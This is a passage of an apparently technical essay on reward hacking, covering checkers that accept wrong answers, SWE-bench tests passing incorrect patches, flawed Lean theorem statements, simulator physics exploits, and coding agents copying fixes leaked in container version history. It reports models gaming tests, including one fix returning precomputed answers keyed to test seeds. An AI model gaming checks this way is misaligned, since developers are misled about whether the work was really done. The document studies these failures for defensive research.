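SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues, has the same problem as SWE-Gym. OpenAI reviewed 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

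### A prompt and a checker that disagree

Helff and colleagues studied a task with two specifications that differ. A model reads descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to write a logical rule that separates them. These are two possible answers:

```prolog
% a general rule: a train with a red car is eastbound
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

% a list of the eastbound trains
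eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1).
```

The task in the prompt is to write a minimal rule "capturing the key underlying relational pattern". The checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so it accepts the list. The checker has a bug if the prompt is taken as the specification, but if the checker's own criterion is the specification, the code is correct and the specification is wrong. Training uses only the checker, so a policy can learn to ignore the parts of the prompt that the checker doesn't test.

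Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes submitted lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini submitted 0 lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the problems.

These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so comparing them can't show what caused the lists. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, one with the ordinary checker and the other with a checker that renamed the trains and cars before applying the answer, so that `train0` might become `t1`. A list fails after the renaming, but the rule about red cars still works. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, a gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while for the other copy it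 stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, although it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

A restricted answer language could have had the same effect as renaming. A grammar with no names for individual trains or cars excludes the lists, as well as GPT-5's answers that looked like rules but named particular cars. Neither method would stop an answer that described every eastbound train by its full set of colours and shapes, because renaming doesn't change those. Preventing that would require turning the prompt's word "minimal" into a limit on the rule's length.

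### Wrong fixes that pass unit tests

The tasks that developers use to train and test coding agents have a similar gap between description and checker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured it on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and had it try to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs, usually 6 to 12.

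On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. The first version of the paper reported 28.6%, but in three of the tasks it counted, the only patches that passed were the correct fix, which the model had submitted as an exploit.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Any difference from the correct fix | Difference on an input the issue describes |
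|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The second column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be valid. The last row is closest to training, where a policy doesn't see the answer. The sample is small and covers only two software projects.

These attackers were told to cheat. To see what happens without such instructions, Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. On a case that the issue described, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the correct fix, and a language model judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. The figure rises to 10.5% if it includes every fix that either this model or a second one judged wrong. No person checked the verdicts. One of the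 wrong fixes checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table.

If we take the issue report as the specification, these are all bugs in the tests. But a weaker language would not prevent them, because unit tests are already very simple and the problem is that there are too few of them. In another training set, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated changes that programmers had submitted together with the fix. A patch that ignored the issue could earn full reward on those tasks, however well written the tests were.

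More tests do help. After a wider search of the same training data, Rajan had 324 wrong fixes and, for 290 of them, produced a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. Running the new tests on the correct fix was essential, because in an earlier experiment 65 of 105 tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct fix.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 19.78% of previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents then failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that some of the new tests were initially too strict. On 53 of the 500 tasks, they required particular features of the reference fix, so Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove them.

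### Theorems that Lean states differently

Mathematics is a cleaner comparison, because the specification is usually precise before anyone translates it into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 findings. Many problems appear in several versions, and most findings are warnings, for instance that a denominator might be zero, so the total is not a count of defects.

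A smaller group of 398 findings comes with a machine-checked certificate that the statement is unprovable, is trivially true, or relies on an unsound axiom. Half of these, including all 199 findings about axioms, come from one collection, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a system could cite an unsound one instead of proving anything.

Some of the warnings arise because Lean is a total language. Like Turner, its designers gave every operation a value, so 2/0 is 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. The statement (a − b) + b = a is therefore true for integers but false for natural numbers whenever b is larger than a. Lean accepts both versions. Division by zero accounts for 1,518 findings and subtraction for 796.

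Flawed statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with certified defects, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that leaves out part of the original problem can raise scores, because it is easier to prove.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers theorems from 50 papers, which were translated into Lean, reviewed by hand and then audited by AI models. The results come close to a count of errors under the perfect-implementation test. In 11 cases the translation was wrong, which is an implementation error. In seven others the translation was faithful, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Those are specification errors.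 People who write rewards are seldom as careful as authors in the *Annals*, so specification errors are probably a larger share of their mistakes.

Optimizers can also help find these errors. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) corrected ProofNet, another of the five collections, partly by running an AI prover on the statements and reading its proofs for flaws it had exploited. Together with manual review and a search for counterexamples, this found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries.

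### What the published counts measure

Nobody seems to have sorted a large set of reward hacks by whether the code or the specification was at fault. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) has the most detailed counts, from 3,632 runs in which agents exploited command-line tasks. In 2,243 of them, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic, and in 1,071 it made up the expected output. These categories overlap, and they describe what the agent did without identifying the cause. A program with no real logic may pass because a test is missing or because the task description was vague. The agents also had instructions to look for exploits.

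Other classifications divide the causes differently. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes rewards that give the right goals the wrong weights, use a poor measure of the right goal, or measure it in too narrow a setting. All three are specification errors, so the classification has no category for coding bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary between them fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues would count even exploits of a simulator's physics as misspecification, since the designer wrongly assumed that the simulator had no bugs. That is reasonable for explaining why designers are surprised, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to fix the simulator or the reward.

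*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. A developer can count them separately by writing down the goal before coding the reward, recording every hack found in training, and checking whether a perfect implementation of the goal would still have rewarded each one. If it would have, the hack is a specification error. If 25 of 30 hacks are specification errors, having a second person review the goal would help more than a new reward language.

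## Does a restricted reward help when the simulator is unrestricted?

A carefully reviewed goal in a very simple language can still reward the wrong behaviour, because the reward is only a small part of the code that runs during training. The warehouse table reads events such as `wet` and `dock`, which a labelling function computes from each action and the simulator's states before and after it. The labelling function and the simulator are both ordinary programs, often thousands of times longer than the table. A critic can therefore argue that a weaker reward language removes none of the difficulty and just leaves it in unrestricted code.

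### The halting flag

A short proof supports the critic. It uses a reward machine with two states, Waiting and Done, which gives a reward of 1 when the event `halted` moves it from Waiting to Done. The environment contains a Turing machine M and its tape. The environment runs M for one more step each time the agent acts, regardless of the action, and raises a flag once M halts. The labelling function reports `halted` when the flag is up.

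An agent can earn a reward here if and only if M halts. A procedure that decided, for every environment, whether an agent can earn a reward would therefore solve the halting problem. The reward has two states and the labelling function copies one bit, so simplifying them further would not help.

Discounting makes the result less severe. If M stops at step n, the reward is worth γⁿ, or about 0.00004 for γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000. Running the environment for 1,000 steps therefore shows whether the agent can earn more than that. It doesn't show whether the value is exactly zero, which matters to an author who wants to know whether a forbidden event can ever happen.

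The environment in this proof is contrived, but very simple physics can have the same property. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that one ball bouncing off fixed walls on a flat table can carry out any computation. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every starting point and target region, whether the ball will reach the region. But the construction stores the Turing machine's tape in the digits of the ball's position, so it needs unlimited precision. A standard double-precision number has room for about 33 cells of that tape. The theorem rules out a general method for exact physics, but implies little about any particular simulator.

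### When the labels are wrong

Methods that learn reward machines usually assume an error-free labelling function, an assumption that *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls unrealistic for robot sensors.

Small errors add up because some transitions are permanent. If the floor sensor wrongly reports `wet` in 0.1% of steps, a robot that makes a perfect 200-step delivery still ends in Failed about 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

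A policy can also exploit wrong labels. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent had to dig for gold using an unreliable model of which squares contained it. One method treated each reading as independent evidence, and its agents usually learned to dig in the same square repeatedly. If the model gives an empty square a 10% chance of containing gold, treating ten digs there as independent raises the estimated chance of having found gold to 65%. A method that recognised repeated readings of one square as related was much more robust. Changing the reward machine would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the labels and how the agent combined them.

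### Exploits of simulated physics

Optimizers have exploited simulators since at least the 1990s. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many of the early cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), including these, in which evolution was the optimizer:

| Intended result | What evolved | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk (Karl Sims, 1994) | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Reward: it measured average speed over the ground |
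| Creatures that swim (also Sims) | Bodies that twitched small parts very fast | Dynamics: errors in calculating fast motion supplied free energy |
| Soft robots that move | Bodies with very few cells | Dynamics: the simulator used longer time steps for small bodies, so they sank into the ground and it pushed them out |
| A smooth stop for a landing aircraft | An enormous braking force | Dynamics: the number overflowed to zero, which the score treated as a gentle stop |

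Reinforcement learning agents exploit similar faults. *AI Finds A Way* describes hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The designers rewarded the agents for hiding from the other team or finding it, which was what they wanted the agents to do.

These faults persist in modern robotics simulators. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), some policies completed tasks with hinged or sliding objects by pushing repeatedly to counteract inconsistent physics. They achieved the stated result, but because the fault was again in the simulator's dynamics, their method might not work on a real object.

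A simulator can also fail to reward good behaviour. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that put a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres, though they weren't touching, and it removed the false overlap at once. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures included an ejection of this kind. After the researchers corrected a threshold in the collision code, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

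The success check and its labels worked here, since the can was outside the simulated basket. Zhou and colleagues were evaluating finished models, but a policy training in this simulator would have lost reward for correct placements.

### Learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts what happens next and then continues from its own predictions. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of the video game Doom. The agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which doesn't work in the real game.

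*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) shows a video model predicting a successful grasp when the real robot, given the same actions, misses the object. A separate network computes the reward from the predicted frames. If this network correctly recognises a grasp in frames that the video model predicted wrongly, the fault is in the dynamics. *WoVR* reduces such errors by starting some predictions close to the critical moment, so that fewer mistakes build up, and by retraining the video model on the improved policy's behaviour.

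*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a case in which both parts failed. Singh trained simulators of a four-legged robot on 200 seconds of recorded walking that contained no falls. One network predicted the robot's motion, and another predicted foot contacts and falls, so it was part of the labelling function. For policies trained in these simulators, the simulators predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes, but the policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator.

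To test the labels separately, Singh gave the simulators the robot's true history just before real falls. The simulators predicted at most 12% of falls that were less than 0.2 seconds away. Their dynamics were also unreliable, because the policies had moved into states far from anything in the recording.

### Answers left in the container

For a coding agent, the environment is a software container with a copy of the project it must repair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic-SWE* that their training containers included the project's later version history, which contained the correct fix. In one run, the share of attempts that used a command reaching into this history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar leak of reference code. On one set of tasks, the policy used the leaked code in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded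 attempts.

Such copying is listed in the previous section as a specification error, but the environment is what needs fixing. Liu and colleagues deleted the later history.

They also found faults in the labels. In these tasks, the unit tests are the labelling function that determines whether a patch counts as a solution. One task asked for a fix to a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only test that determined the reward called the function but ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

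### Finite environments are decidable but often too large

The halting-flag proof needs an environment with both unlimited memory and unlimited time. If the author asks only about the first 1,000 steps, a program can run M for 1,000 steps and check the flag. In a finite environment, even with no time limit, a program can search every state for one that earns a reward.

For a simple warehouse this is practical. On a floor of 50 by 50 squares, the robot can be in 2,500 places and the package in 2,501, including the gripper. With the four states of the reward machine, that makes about 25 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can search. But if the robot has a six-joint arm and the model allows 180 positions per joint, each combination has about 34 trillion possible arm poses. A time limit may not help enough, because four possible moves over 200 steps give about 10¹²⁰ sequences.

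### Models with continuous motion

Engineers can use a hybrid automaton instead of dividing the world into squares. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes and variables that change continuously within each mode. A robot might have modes for driving and charging, and a variable for the battery level. Reachability is the question of whether the system can ever get into a given state, such as a collision.

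Whether a program can always answer this depends on what the model's language allows. The table simplifies results from *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) and *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011). A variable's rate is how fast it changes.

| What the model may contain | Warehouse example | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks that can be reset | A deadline 60 seconds after pick-up | Yes |
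| Variables whose rates lie in fixed ranges and which restart whenever their range changes | A distance counter that restarts at each change of speed | Yes |
| Clocks and one stopwatch that can pause | A timer that counts only driving time | No |
| Variables that never decrease between resets, with a time limit | The same timer, over ten minutes | Yes |
| Variables that can rise or fall, with a time limit | A battery that drains and recharges, over ten minutes | No |

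A pausing timer and a rechargeable battery are ordinary features to want in a model. An answer of "no" means that no method works for every model of that kind, although a tool may still handle a model of a particular warehouse.

A time limit was enough to settle the halting-flag question, but it isn't enough in the last row because it doesn't limit the number of mode changes. A model can switch modes after half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, fitting infinitely many steps of a computation into one second. A simulator with a fixed time step can't do this.

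Decidable problems can also take a long time to solve. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the fourth row's problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so its worst cases need exponential time. Simulators that model friction and collisions in detail go well beyond the decidable rows. An engineer who wants a proof usually has to write a simpler model and then show separately that it matches the simulator closely enough.

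### A simple reward makes faults easier to find

Behaviour alone may not show whether a fault is in the reward or the world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward in the true environment would reverse it too.

A small reward machine helps because a developer can quickly rule it out as the source of a bug. Suppose a robot earns full reward without delivering the package. The developer compares the event log with a replay of the run. If the log records `dock` when the robot was somewhere else, the labelling function is wrong. If the robot reached the dock by driving through a shelf, the simulator's dynamics are wrong. If the events and the physics were both right, the error must be in the reward machine's table, which has only a few entries to check.

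Zhou and colleagues used a more exact version of this method. They replayed recorded episodes with the same actions and success check, but changed one physics setting. Some failures became successes, which showed that the physics had determined the result. They also found that the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so the learned policies were not the cause.

This method requires the labels and the dynamics to be separate. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), one network predicts both the next video frames and whether the task has succeeded. Training the two predictions together made the video follow the robot's actions more closely, but one mistake in the network can produce both a false grasp and the false label that rewards it.

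### Testing in more than one simulator

An exploit that depends on one simulator's mistakes should stop working in another. A reward machine makes it easier to compare scores across simulators because the same table can run in both, and only the labelling function needs adapting. *UniLab* (2026) moved policies in both directions between two simulators and kept each policy's original reward settings, so that any change in score came from the simulator.

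Zhou and colleagues placed the same can in the same basket in 300 positions, without a robot. The can flew out in 91% of them in the PhysX engine and 5% in another engine, MuJoCo. With a stiffer contact setting, the rate in MuJoCo rose to 42%, so a test in one other simulator with its default settings may not reveal how common a fault is. Varying the settings within one simulator can also expose exploits. For example, checking the floor a hundred times a second instead of ten would catch the robot from the first section, which crossed a wet patch between two checks.

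Training in several simulators may prevent some exploits from developing. *PolySim* (2025) trained a humanoid robot's policy this way and reports a 52.8% improvement in execution success in MuJoCo over a policy trained only in IsaacSim.

For coding agents, the second environment can be the same container without the leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the later history from one benchmark's containers, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%.

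None of these tests catches a fault that all the environments share. If every simulator uses the same faulty labelling code, or every reward table lacks a `drop` event, the exploit will work in all of them. When two simulators disagree, a developer still needs other evidence, ideally from a real robot, to know which is right.

### Guarantees that survive

Some guarantees about a reward machine hold in every environment, including the one with the Turing machine. The same sequence of events always earns the same reward. A potential-based shaping bonus cancels over a full loop of the machine's states. A tool can prove that the warehouse table never gives its reward unless `pickup` and then `dock` appear in the log. These guarantees are about reported events, so they hold even if the labelling function reports a `dock` that never happened.

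A guarantee about the robot's behavior can hold only relative to a stated model of the environment. For example, a search of the 25 million combinations could prove that no policy earns the reward unless the package reaches the dock, provided that the floor is that grid and packages move only with the gripper. The proof would not apply to a simulator in which packages can slide through walls.

A developer who states the model can see which assumptions to check, and some are easy to check. Liu and colleagues deleted version history with a procedure that could fail without stopping the run, so they checked each container for remaining branches or links to outside copies. They found that an earlier run had trained for 240 steps without the deletion.

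Small errors in the dynamics are harder to rule out. "Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" gives a bound for finite environments with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any set of next states. If

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

then there are no two policies for which the simulator prefers one by more than ε and the real world prefers the other by more than ε. With γ = 0.99, total reward can reach 100. Keeping such reversals to 1 or less requires δ below about 0.0001, so in every state the simulator may misplace at most 0.01% of the probability. The worst state sets δ, so a single position in which the simulator always throws out a can that would really stay put makes δ equal to 1. The guarantee then covers little more than one step of planning.
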